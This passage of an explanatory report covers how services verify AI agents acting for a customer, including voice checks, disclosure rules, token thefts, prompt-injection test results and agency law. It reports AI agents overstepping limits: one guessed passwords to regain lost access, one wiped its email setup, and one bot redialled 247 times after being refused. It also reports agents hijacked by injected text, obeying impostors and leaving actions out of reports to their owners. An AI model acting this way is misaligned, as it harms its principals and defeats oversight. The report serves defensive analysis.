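| Account questions | Knowledge of Ana's details | Passes | Passes |
| One-time code | Access to Ana's messages | Passes if it can read them or she passes the code on | Passes if the thief can read them or tricks her |
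| Voice recognition | Resemblance to Ana's voice | Passes with a good clone | Passes with a good clone |
| Call back to the number on file | Who answers Ana's phone | Passes if she confirms | Usually fails |
| Authorization recorded beforehand | Ana's grant | Passes if it can show that it is the agent she named | Fails unless it can pass for that agent |

A call-back and a recorded authorization are the only checks that can give the provider Ana's own statement of what she permits. The other checks test for something that only Ana is assumed to have or know. Once she shares it with an agent, those checks can't distinguish an authorized agent from an impostor.

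### Account questions

A representative might ask for Ana's date of birth, her account number and the amount of her last bill. Her agent can answer because she told it, but so can the agent of a thief who found her details in a stolen email account.

Software has become much better at answering a representative's questions. According to Business Insider, the same reporter had tried a similar experiment with a bank six months before the internet-provider call. The reporter had to guess what the representative would ask, save each answer as an audio file and play the right one quickly, whereas the agent in the later call answered by itself.

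Representatives also handle more sensitive secrets. In March 2026 the FCC proposed that only call centres in the United States should deal with passwords, Social Security numbers and multifactor login details, according to JD Supra's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers*. The proposal might reduce leaks, but an agent that recites Ana's password would pass wherever the representative sits.

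These questions can even favour the impostor. If the representative asks, "Am I speaking to Ana?", a truthful agent has to say no, and the representative may end the call, whereas a thief's agent says yes and goes on to the next question.

### One-time codes and call-backs

The provider can text a one-time code to Ana's mobile and ask the caller to read it back. This shows that the caller can currently get Ana's messages, which is harder than learning her birthday. If her agent runs on her phone and can read her texts, it can pass this check without Ana noticing. If she has to read the code to the agent herself, she at least knows a call is happening.

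She may still not know what the call is about. A message that contains only six digits doesn't mention $58 a month or closing the account, so the code is poor evidence that she agreed to either. Thieves exploit this by persuading people to read out codes whose purpose they have misunderstood.

The representative can learn much more by calling Ana back at the number on file and asking whether she sent an agent, what it may agree to and whether she has changed her mind. A false caller ID doesn't help a thief here, because the new call goes to Ana's real line. If she picks up, she can answer any question about the agent's authority, including whether it may accept a $20 router charge.

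The drawback is that Ana has to be available, and she may have used an agent to avoid this conversation. If software answers her phone, the representative could also end up asking the agent to confirm its own authority.

### An authorization on file

Ana could instead tell the provider about the agent in advance. Many companies let an account holder name someone else who may discuss the account, such as a parent or a flatmate, and some give that person a separate PIN. If the provider accepted agents in the same way, Ana could log in, name the agent and set its PIN. The representative would then know that an agent was calling and that Ana had approved it. Ana could also cancel the agent's PIN without changing her own.

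This would be delegation rather than impersonation. How much it proves depends on the form she filled in. A box marked "may manage my account" would let the agent close it, as a broad access token would. A form with no end date would still be on file on 2 February, two days after her permission ran out. The PIN is also one more secret to protect, and a thief who got it would sound just like the agent.

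### Voice recognition

Some companies compare a caller's voice with an earlier recording. Software turns both into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. The company sets the minimum score needed to pass. With a higher minimum, fewer strangers pass, but Ana may fail when she has a cold.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used software of this kind to find similar-sounding pairs among 220 speakers. The software represented each voice as 192 numbers and scored the similarity of two voices from −1 to 1. On average, a speaker's closest match scored 0.6. A clone should score higher, because its maker starts from the person's own voice.

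Barrington and colleagues then tested human listeners. They cloned each speaker with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only two of the speaker's recorded answers. Then 304 people listened to pairs of clips, without knowing that some were AI-generated, and judged whether both came from the same person:

| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
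| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% |
| Two different speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |

A clone was therefore far more convincing than a real person with a similar voice. The experiment didn't measure how often clones get past voice recognition software, which may detect things that people miss. But even a perfect match wouldn't show whether Ana had cloned her voice for her agent or a thief had cloned it.

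### Can people hear that a voice is synthetic?

Another 300 people in the same study heard one clip at a time and judged whether the voice was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Roughly one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller difference. Listeners heard 80 voices, half of them AI-generated, and judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, as Euronews (2025) reported. Most listeners recognised generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular. A representative is therefore more likely to notice an agent that uses a generic voice than one that uses a clone of Ana's.

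Error rates like these are a serious problem when most callers are human. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 callers are agents with cloned voices, and the representatives do as well as Barrington's listeners. They would suspect 6 of the 10 agents and about 323 of the 990 humans, so fewer than one suspicion in 50 would be correct.

A representative on a real call hears more of the voice than the listeners in Barrington's study did. Their clips lasted about five seconds on average, and they did better with longer ones. But they knew that some of the voices were fake and had no other task, while a representative is also doing other work, such as looking up a tariff. The representative who spent five minutes on the phone with the reporter's agent showed no suspicion.

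Research from 2026 has produced much the same results. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified voices significantly better than chance, as the 60.8% above also was. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 people marked the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. Labels about where a recording came from had no significant overall effect on how well they did, although a study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

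### Detection software

Companies can also buy software that checks for signs of a synthetic voice. Barrington and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such tools mostly analyse recordings afterwards, and that detecting a fake during a call was still a considerable technical challenge. Reality Defender now sells a product that estimates in real time how likely it is that a voice is AI-generated. Business Insider's description of the product includes no error rate.

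Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms. Among the same 1,000 callers, software that is right 99% of the time about both humans and agents would flag about 10 agents and about 10 humans, so half of its alarms would be wrong.

A flagged caller may also be a disabled person using a device that turns their words into an AI-generated voice. A provider that hung up on every synthetic voice would cut off these customers. In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), the National Consumer Law Center and other advocacy groups asked the FCC not to count those voices as artificial. They also strongly opposed letting AI listen in on calls across a whole telephone network, an idea the FCC had raised.

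Even a correct alarm shows only that the caller is AI. The software would flag Ana's agent and a thief's agent alike, so a provider that wants to know whether Ana gave permission has to use the other checks.

### How Google's agent introduces itself

When Google's agent calls a business, it identifies itself as an automated system calling on a customer's behalf, and Google monitors and records the call, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). For example, someone who searches for "roofer near me" can ask Google to check prices. After the customer answers a few questions about the job and chooses to get the results by text or email, the agent calls roofers that match. The customer usually has a summary within half an hour.

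The introduction is only a claim, but the roofer has little reason to doubt it. Google says these calls are for booking appointments and asking about waiting times, prices, availability, opening hours and stock. None of this requires access to an existing customer's account. If the caller is lying about having a customer, the roofer loses a few minutes giving a quote or, at worst, holds an appointment for someone who never comes.

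Ana's provider has more to lose from a false caller, who could change her contract or cut off her connection, so the same introduction would not be enough.

Google also calls businesses on its own behalf, to check the details in their listings. It makes these calls from a set of designated numbers and promises that the caller will not ask for money or personal information. Anyone who claims to be calling from Google and asks for a card number is therefore an impostor. A fraudster could still pass this check at first by asking only harmless questions.

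### When a company refuses to deal with an agent

Smart Customer Service's *Companies Need to Set AI Agent Interaction Policies and Procedures* describes a man who tried to cancel a streaming subscription through an app. The app's bot called the company, which refused because its policy was to accept cancellations only from customers themselves. The bot called back, got the same answer, and then called 247 more times.

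The story is second-hand, from a LinkedIn post by John Walter, president of the Contact Center AI Association, who was about to launch a company selling tools for such situations. The article names neither the streaming company nor the app. Still, the incentives it describes are plausible. Another call costs the bot's operator almost nothing, while the company has to pay someone to answer.

A direct-contact rule protects customers from impostors who try to cancel the customer's service. It also benefits a company that wants to keep its subscribers, but Walter warned that refusing a genuine cancellation could create legal risk under US rules on automatically renewing subscriptions. The rule stops agents that identify themselves as agents, but it is hard to enforce against others because a representative may well accept an agent that has the customer's details and voice.

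Daniel O'Sullivan, an analyst at Gartner, told Business Insider that customers want to hand over this kind of request and that companies will eventually have to adapt. In the Smart Customer Service article, Dan Miller argues that companies need terms defining what customers' agents may do and when the company's legal department will accept an agent's instructions. Under such terms, Ana's provider could let an agent ask about prices without a check, but require a recorded authorization for a new contract and a call-back before closing an account.

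### US rules on AI voices

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden robocalls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "an artificial or pre-recorded voice" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as the National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments* explains. The Act already restricted calls with such voices. According to Shankaran (2026), founder of the calling-software company CallSphere, callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent, must say who is responsible for the call and must offer a way to opt out.

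The Act mainly protects people from calls they didn't ask for, but Ana's agent is calling a company that invites calls from customers. IAPP's *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI powered robocalls* notes that which rules apply depends partly on whether the number is a mobile, a home landline or a business line. An agent that calls the provider's customer-service line may therefore face different rules from one that calls a roofer's mobile.

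The 2024 ruling did not require a caller to announce that it was an AI. The FCC (2024) proposed such a rule on 7 August. It would have required callers using an AI-generated voice to say so clearly at the start of the call, except for disabled callers who use the technology to communicate, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. The draft definition covered calls that an AI places but not calls that an AI answers, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts*.

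The consumer groups wanted a narrower rule, requiring an announcement when the AI holds a conversation or imitates a particular person, because those calls can mislead people about whom they are talking to. They saw no need for one on a simple appointment reminder, where a person has decided every word and it makes no difference who reads it out. Ana's agent would hold a conversation on every call, and if it used a cloned voice, it would also imitate a particular person.

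By May 2026 the FCC had not turned the proposal into a binding rule, according to Shankaran. Its order of 1 October 2026 under the same Act changed how people opt out of informational calls and made it easier for banks to send fraud alerts (*FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*). That month the FCC also took comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organizations call mobile phones with AI voices without consent (Swenson 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*).

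### The EU's duty to disclose

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A company that provides an AI system for talking to people must design it so that they learn from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

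The duty falls on the company that provides the agent. If Ana lived in the EU and used the agent only for her household, she would have no disclosure duty under the Act, but the provider would still have to build in the announcement.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it acts for. The second disclosure would tell the broadband provider which customer the agent claims to represent. The guidelines are not legally binding (Ravia and Hammer, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026), so a company whose agent disclosed only that it is artificial could argue that it had done what the Act itself requires.

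For phone calls, the European Commission (2026) recommends that the agent explicitly say it is an AI at the beginning and repeat this in longer conversations. A special tone by itself is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". So "Hello, I'm Ana's assistant" would not be enough, but "Hello, I'm an AI agent calling for Ana" should be fine. The agent must also say it is an AI when someone asks.

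The duty doesn't cover a call answered by the provider's own AI if no person is meant to hear the exchange. But if the call might pass to a human representative, the Commission expects the developer to have designed the agent to introduce itself to that person.

None of this proves that Ana sent the agent. A thief's agent could open with the same sentence, and only the part about Ana would be false. The announcement still helps a careful representative, who knows not to rely on a familiar voice and can look for an authorization on file or call Ana back. A less careful one might believe the agent's other claims because it said it was an AI.

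### Carrying proof of permission in a call

The signed records that carriers attach to calls have no field for Ana's $60 limit or her signature, and a stated reason for calling is only the caller's claim.

In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that better evidence could come from the EU's digital identity wallets and proposed business wallets. These could hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity and of what it is authorized to do. An agent could send such an attestation to a website fairly easily, but the footnote does not explain how it would present one to a person on the telephone.

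The provider could also use CIBA, the standard for asking a user's approval on another device, to send the $58 offer to Ana's phone while the agent waits on the line. As with the texted code, this works only if the agent can't press "approve" for her.

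## Stolen credentials, hijacked agents and mistaken principals

Suppose a provider receives a request to change Ana's plan, and the token sent with it passes every check the provider makes. The request could still come from a thief who copied the token. It could also come from Ana's real agent, acting on instructions from a web page or from a stranger it mistook for Ana.

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

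Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, by giving it OAuth tokens. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, stored these tokens in its cloud systems.

In 2025 an intruder stole tokens that gave access to many companies' Salesforce accounts. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories from March to June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from the Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and other credentials.

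In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The damage varied. The software company Elastic, for example, found that its Salesforce data was safe but one email account had been exposed.

Salesforce received valid tokens with requests for data that Drift had permission to read. Larsen and colleagues write that the problem did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's own platform. Drift's AI model didn't malfunction either, because the intruder didn't need to talk to the chat agent.

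Services could have detected the intruder by network address. Genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and Salesloft told its partners to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. Some of the intruder's connections came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have refused these requests.

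Tokens that work only with a private key would also have stopped a thief who had nothing but the tokens. But this thief was inside Drift's cloud systems and could have taken the private key too if Salesloft had stored it next to the tokens.

Short-lived access tokens would have given only limited protection, because the intruder also had the refresh tokens to renew them. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

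### The keys to 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Each agent has an API key, a secret string that works like a password for its account. The founder has said that AI wrote all of the site's code.

On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained the API keys of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations. Some of the conversations included keys for other services, such as OpenAI's, so Moltbook's mistake also put accounts on those services at risk.

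A stranger with an agent's key could have posted and sent messages as that agent. Other users would have seen the usual name, followers and reputation score, and Moltbook's server would have received the correct key. Wiz describes what the exposure made possible, not an actual criminal attack.

Even before the leak, a key proved little about who controlled an account. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI or a person running a script.

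Moltbook fixed the problem in four rounds and finished less than three hours after Wiz's report. After the second round, Wiz found it could still edit other accounts' posts, and changed one to prove it. An attacker could have used the same access to plant instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read.

Moltbook could have stored only public keys and had each agent sign its posts with a private key that never left the agent's own system. Reading the database would then not have helped anyone sign as an agent. But outsiders could also change the database, so an intruder might have replaced an agent's public key with their own. To detect that, readers would need to get the public key from another source, such as the operator's website, as in Web Bot Auth.

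### When an agent follows someone else's text

Changing Ana's keys doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need them. Her agent reads many pages while it looks for a better price, and Anthropic warns that any page an agent visits could carry an attack. Suppose one page contains planted text that leads the agent to accept $60 from a company whose rivals charge $52. The agent signs the acceptance with its own key, under Ana's real grant, at a price she allowed.

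The company can verify the agent, its operator and Ana's signature, and all three are genuine, but these credentials don't show why the agent made the request. Ana may not find out about the request, because planted text can also lead an agent to leave it out of its report to her.

The consequences can be worse than a poor deal. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for injections that make an agent send emails or carry out bank transactions, so that the company could fix those weaknesses before criminals found them.

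*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents the hijacking of a working agent in a laboratory. The agent, called Ash, kept a link in its memory to a set of rules that a researcher other than its owner could edit. After the researcher added new rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, sent emails without its owner's permission and removed people from a chat server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

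The other people and agents saw messages and actions from Ash's real account. A stored fingerprint of the rules would have revealed that someone had edited them, but Ash had accepted the original version from the same stranger. A better safeguard would have been for the chat server to request confirmation from Ash's owner before removing anyone.

### How often injection succeeds

AI companies now publish results from tests in which they attack their own models. These are some of the figures from 2026:

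| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.70% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, 129 browser scenarios | 0% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives the share of attacks the model withstood (99.79%, up from 96.23%). The second comes from Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 and applies when the model reasons at length before acting. The Decoder reported the other two. Gray Swan is an outside security firm. The tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the table doesn't show which company's model is safer.

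The improvement within each test is large. In OpenAI's test, attacks went from succeeding about once in 27 tries to about once in 476. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, a system whose attacks OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

A test that uses only human attackers can make a model look much safer than it is. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on an older model, GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

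The table shows no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can keep trying.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, show that repeated attempts can make an attacker much more likely to hijack an agent in some settings. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

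If each attempt on the screen-based system had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded about 98% of the time. The much slower rise suggests that some tasks were easy to attack and others resisted almost any number of attempts. The risk to Ana therefore depends on her agent's task as well as the model it uses.

Newer or more capable models are not always harder to hijack. In the test where Opus 5 had a 3.70% attack success rate, Anthropic measured 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. A provider that knew which model Ana's agent used could estimate the risk better, but still couldn't tell whether a particular request came from an injection.

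Shapira and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The 2026 results show that training can make successful attacks much rarer, but they don't give a third party any way to recognize the ones that remain.

### Why it helps to approve a specific transaction

The third party can do more about injection by checking the requested action than by checking the agent's identity. Suppose Ana has approved a cart containing one router at $109, and planted text then leads her agent to order a different router. Her own agent still signs the order, so an identity check passes. But the new cart's fingerprint doesn't match the one in Ana's mandate, so the merchant refuses the order.

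If Ana has only set limits in advance, a hijacked agent can still do anything within them. It could pay $120 for a router that another listed shop sells for $109, and her limits would only cap the loss at $11.

All this assumes that Ana saw the right terms when she approved them. If the injection happened earlier and affected the limits the agent drafted, as in the camera purchase that Aviv and colleagues staged, the signature protects the attacker's terms.

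Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which the agent holds no credentials. The user approves a standardized description of one operation, such as "change to the $58 plan". Separate software holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only that operation. The agent therefore has no general-purpose token for a hijacker to misuse or a thief to steal.

Another system in their survey, ToolFence, checks where sensitive values came from. It could treat an account number from Ana's instructions differently from one the agent copied off a web page. Zhou and Zhang argue that information can be useful without authorizing an action. For example, an agent can look up a recipient's address in a trusted directory, but the directory entry doesn't give it permission to send that recipient Ana's records.

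### Agents that mistake a stranger for their owner

Ana's agent also has to check that its instructions come from Ana. If it mistakes a stranger for her, it will present her genuine credentials while acting on the stranger's instructions.

*Agents of Chaos* mainly studies this kind of confusion. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an AI model lasting memory, tools and messaging accounts. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine, and access to email and the chat service Discord. Four ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

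A researcher changed their display name to match that of Chris, the owner of the AI agent Ash. In a channel where Ash had already talked with the researcher, it noticed that the account still had the researcher's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris. It then followed the researcher's orders to delete the files containing its memory and settings, and to give someone else administrative control.

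A later case shows how this deceives other people. A researcher posing as Ash's owner, Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to spread serious accusations against a named person. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients asked what was going on. The emails came from Ash's real account, so checking the sender would have confirmed they were genuine. Recipients would have had to ask Chris to learn that someone else was behind the message.

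The agents often obeyed people who didn't claim to be their owner. The two Claude agents carried out most of the file operations a non-owner requested. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the text of nine of them. Another agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but revealed it when the researcher asked for the full email.

#### A refusal that rested on weak evidence

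The Claude agents did reject one impostor. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate and, to make sure, messaged Andy's Discord account. They received a reply saying it was still Andy.

The agents had reached the right answer, but a thief in control of that account would have given the same reply. Each agent also took the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other proof of identity, they refused to consider it, so an owner who had really lost those accounts could not have regained the agents' trust.

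A company makes a similar mistake if it confirms an agent's authority by messaging the agent's own account. It can avoid this by calling Ana back on her own number.

#### What the study can establish

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often it happens. Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner before one succeeded. In the same study, one agent rejected more than 14 variations of messages disguised as official system commands. Another agent warned a fellow agent about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the agent that received the warning stopped complying.

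The agent that accepted a false owner used Kimi K2.5, and the two that rejected one used Claude. But the impostors took different approaches, so this is not a fair comparison of the models. The low injection rates in the 2026 system cards don't settle the comparison either, because those tests measured attacks hidden in outside content, and here the attacker spoke to the agent directly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord user ID in the agent's standing instructions. That wouldn't help when someone contacts the agent by email or telephone. Ana's agent could instead accept changes to the limits she sets only through an app she has logged in to, and treat everyone else's messages as information. Software outside the model should enforce this rule, because a persuasive stranger might talk the model out of it.

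### Grants that are too broad or too old

Ash made its most destructive mistake after a researcher who was not its owner told it a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, but it had unrestricted control of its machine. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its entire local email setup. The message remained in the mailbox on the email company's server, and Chris had to reinstall the setup.

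The computer accepted Ash's commands because Ash had permission to give them. If Ash had been allowed to delete single messages but not to change the email software, the same poor judgment would not have caused the damage.

The Drift breach shows how a token's scope limits what a thief can reach. With the Salesforce tokens, the intruder could query whole categories of records, including customers, users, support cases and sales opportunities. The intruder also used tokens from Drift's email product, but these worked only for mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues write that the intruder could not access any other mailbox at the same company, and got into only a very small number of the connected ones.

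Companies can easily lose track of the permissions they have granted. *AI Identity* cites an analysis of 27 million software identities, which outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. The software identities include ordinary programs as well as agents, but each may hold permissions that someone has to review and eventually cancel.

After the Drift theft, Salesloft could cancel all the affected OAuth tokens itself. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft had to ask each of them to revoke those keys. A customer who missed the notice could have left a stolen key working long after the theft was public.

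A grant can also stop being valid while an agent is still working. Suppose Ana approves the $58 plan on 9 January, and her agent schedules the change for 12 January, when her old discount ends. She withdraws her permission on 10 January. If the software checked her permission only when it scheduled the change, the new contract will start anyway.

Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem, in which a sub-agent carries on after the agent that hired it has changed its plan. The remedy in both cases is to check permission again when the act takes effect. For this to work, the provider, or whoever runs the schedule, must find out about Ana's withdrawal in time.

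An agent that loses access may try to regain it. During one evaluation, an early version of Claude Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service. It tried guessing common passwords and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic describes such behavior as very rare. Still, ending an agent's session is not enough to keep it out if the service leaves other routes open.

### Matching countermeasures to failures

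Most published countermeasures work against some of these failures and do nothing about others:

| Countermeasure | What it helps against | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Key bound to a device | Use of a copied token elsewhere | A hijacked or mistaken agent that signs with the right key |
| Short lifetime | Stolen and forgotten grants | Misuse before the grant expires |
| Narrow scope or a single transaction | Excessive acts by a thief or a hijacked agent | Harmful acts within the scope |
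| Confirmation by the principal | Acts the principal doesn't want | Careless approval, or an attacker who controls the reply |
| Logs | Uncertainty about what happened | The original harm |

A device-bound key stays in protected hardware, such as a chip in Ana's phone, which makes signatures without releasing the key. Such keys would have made a database leak like Moltbook's far less useful to a thief. They protect less well against someone who has taken control of the phone, because that person can make the chip sign while they control it.

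Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to limit how long Salesforce sessions last, and Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems. Shorter sessions also end access that people have forgotten about, but they do little against prompt injection, since a hijacked agent can accept a contract within seconds of reading the planted text.

Of these measures, only confirmation involves asking Ana about the act itself, so it can help even when her agent has been wrong about everything else. *AI Identity* objects that human approval can't keep pace with autonomous agents, but answering one question about a broadband plan would hardly burden her.

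Logs are most reliable when the service keeps them, because an agent's own account may be wrong. The agent Ash reported deleting the secret, but the email containing it was still there. In the Drift case, the intruder deleted the export jobs from Salesforce but not the underlying logs, so companies could still investigate what data had been taken. The logs recorded the network address behind each request, which let investigators tell the intruder's requests from the real agent's. The name "Drift" alone would not have distinguished them.

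## Who is bound when an agent acts without authority

Suppose Ana opens her February bill and finds that her agent agreed to pay $75 a month. The provider's logs may record which software accepted the offer and which token it used, but whether she has to pay is a legal question. Courts have decided very few disputes about AI agents, so most of the answers below come from applying older rules to them and are probable rather than certain.

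### When a human representative goes too far

The rules are easier to follow when the agent is a person. Suppose Ana asks her flatmate Ben to negotiate a lower price for her, of no more than $60 a month, and he agrees to $75.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Ben has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Ana wants, based on what she has told him. He knows about the $60 ceiling, so he has no actual authority to accept $75.

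Apparent authority depends on what the provider reasonably believes, and that belief must be based on something Ana said or did (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). Ben can commit her to $75 if she phoned the provider to say he would handle her contract and didn't mention the $60 limit. His own claim to speak for her isn't enough, however convincing he sounds.

A New York jury instruction published by the New York State Bar Association (2020) makes the same point and adds that the provider must make reasonable efforts to find out how far Ben's authority goes. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction from the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, also requires the third party to show that it relied on the principal's conduct and was harmed as a result.

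A business can lose when it relies on a signer's apparent authority. In the New Jersey case *Justin Gayles et al. v. Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park, and someone other than the parent had signed the waiver. The park argued that this person had apparent authority to sign for the parent. The court refused to enforce the waiver on the evidence before it.

Under a related rule called estoppel, a deal can also bind Ana if she carelessly led the provider to believe Ben had authority, or if she knew about the mistake and took no reasonable steps to correct it, according to Open Casebook. Apparent authority can outlast her permission. If she withdraws permission on 10 January but tells only Ben, the provider may keep relying on her earlier phone call until it has reason to know she has withdrawn it.

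Finally, she can approve the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She might do this in words, or by keeping the new plan once she knows what it costs. Ben's act then counts as authorized from the start. She has to accept or reject the whole deal, so she can't keep the faster connection and refuse the price.

If none of these rules applies, the provider can't hold Ana to the $75. It can claim its losses from Ben, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do it.

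### Why software is different

All of this assumes that Ben is a person. Under the Restatement, an agent must consent to act for the principal, and a comment to section 1.04 treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), in an agency law textbook, writes that a program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". In law, then, Ana's AI agent is closer to an instrument she uses than to an agent like Ben.

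The law therefore needs another way to connect the software's acts to Ana. In the United States, the main one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Two sections matter most here:

- **Section 9** attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment includes acts of the person's "electronic agent", which it calls a tool. One of its examples is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory data.
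- **Section 14** allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one.

Section 9 also lets the provider prove in any manner that an act was Ana's, including by showing how effective its security procedure is. The comment mentions PINs and public-private key pairs as ways to link a record to a person. Ana can respond with evidence of forgery. A valid signature is therefore good evidence for the provider, but section 9 doesn't make it conclusive.

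The federal E-SIGN statute also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. It leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL) drafted for countries to adopt, covers AI and transactions between machines, including systems whose output is not fully predictable. Article 7 attributes a system's actions by whatever method the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

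Under an exception in Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known the user didn't expect it. So a provider couldn't enforce an obviously absurd acceptance of $7,500 a month, but the exception probably wouldn't cover $75, which looks like an ordinary price.

#### Where lawyers disagree

Ana can be worse off if the law treats her software as a tool than if she had sent a human agent, Ben. She isn't bound when Ben exceeds his instructions, provided she has never contacted the provider herself. But if a tool malfunctions, the law generally holds its user responsible for the result, whether or not the user said anything to the other side.

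Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) for applying agency law to software, which would let courts ask whether a program had exceeded its authority. The opposing argument is that Ana chose the agent and can limit what it does, while the provider can't see her instructions. The provider can also sue Ben, but not the software.

UETA's drafters wrote mainly about programs that follow preset instructions. In their comments, they also anticipated software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to it.

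In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the best-known case on contracts between programs, software had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's trading platform. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could only do what it was programmed to do. This test is difficult to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote its replies in advance.

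### Ana's case, three ways

#### The agent agrees to $75

If the agent used Ana's own login, the provider has a strong case that she is bound, because the acceptance came from her account and was sent by software she had deployed. The provider also has a strong case if she approved a token with a general permission to change her plan, because it can point to that approval as its reason for believing the agent was authorized.

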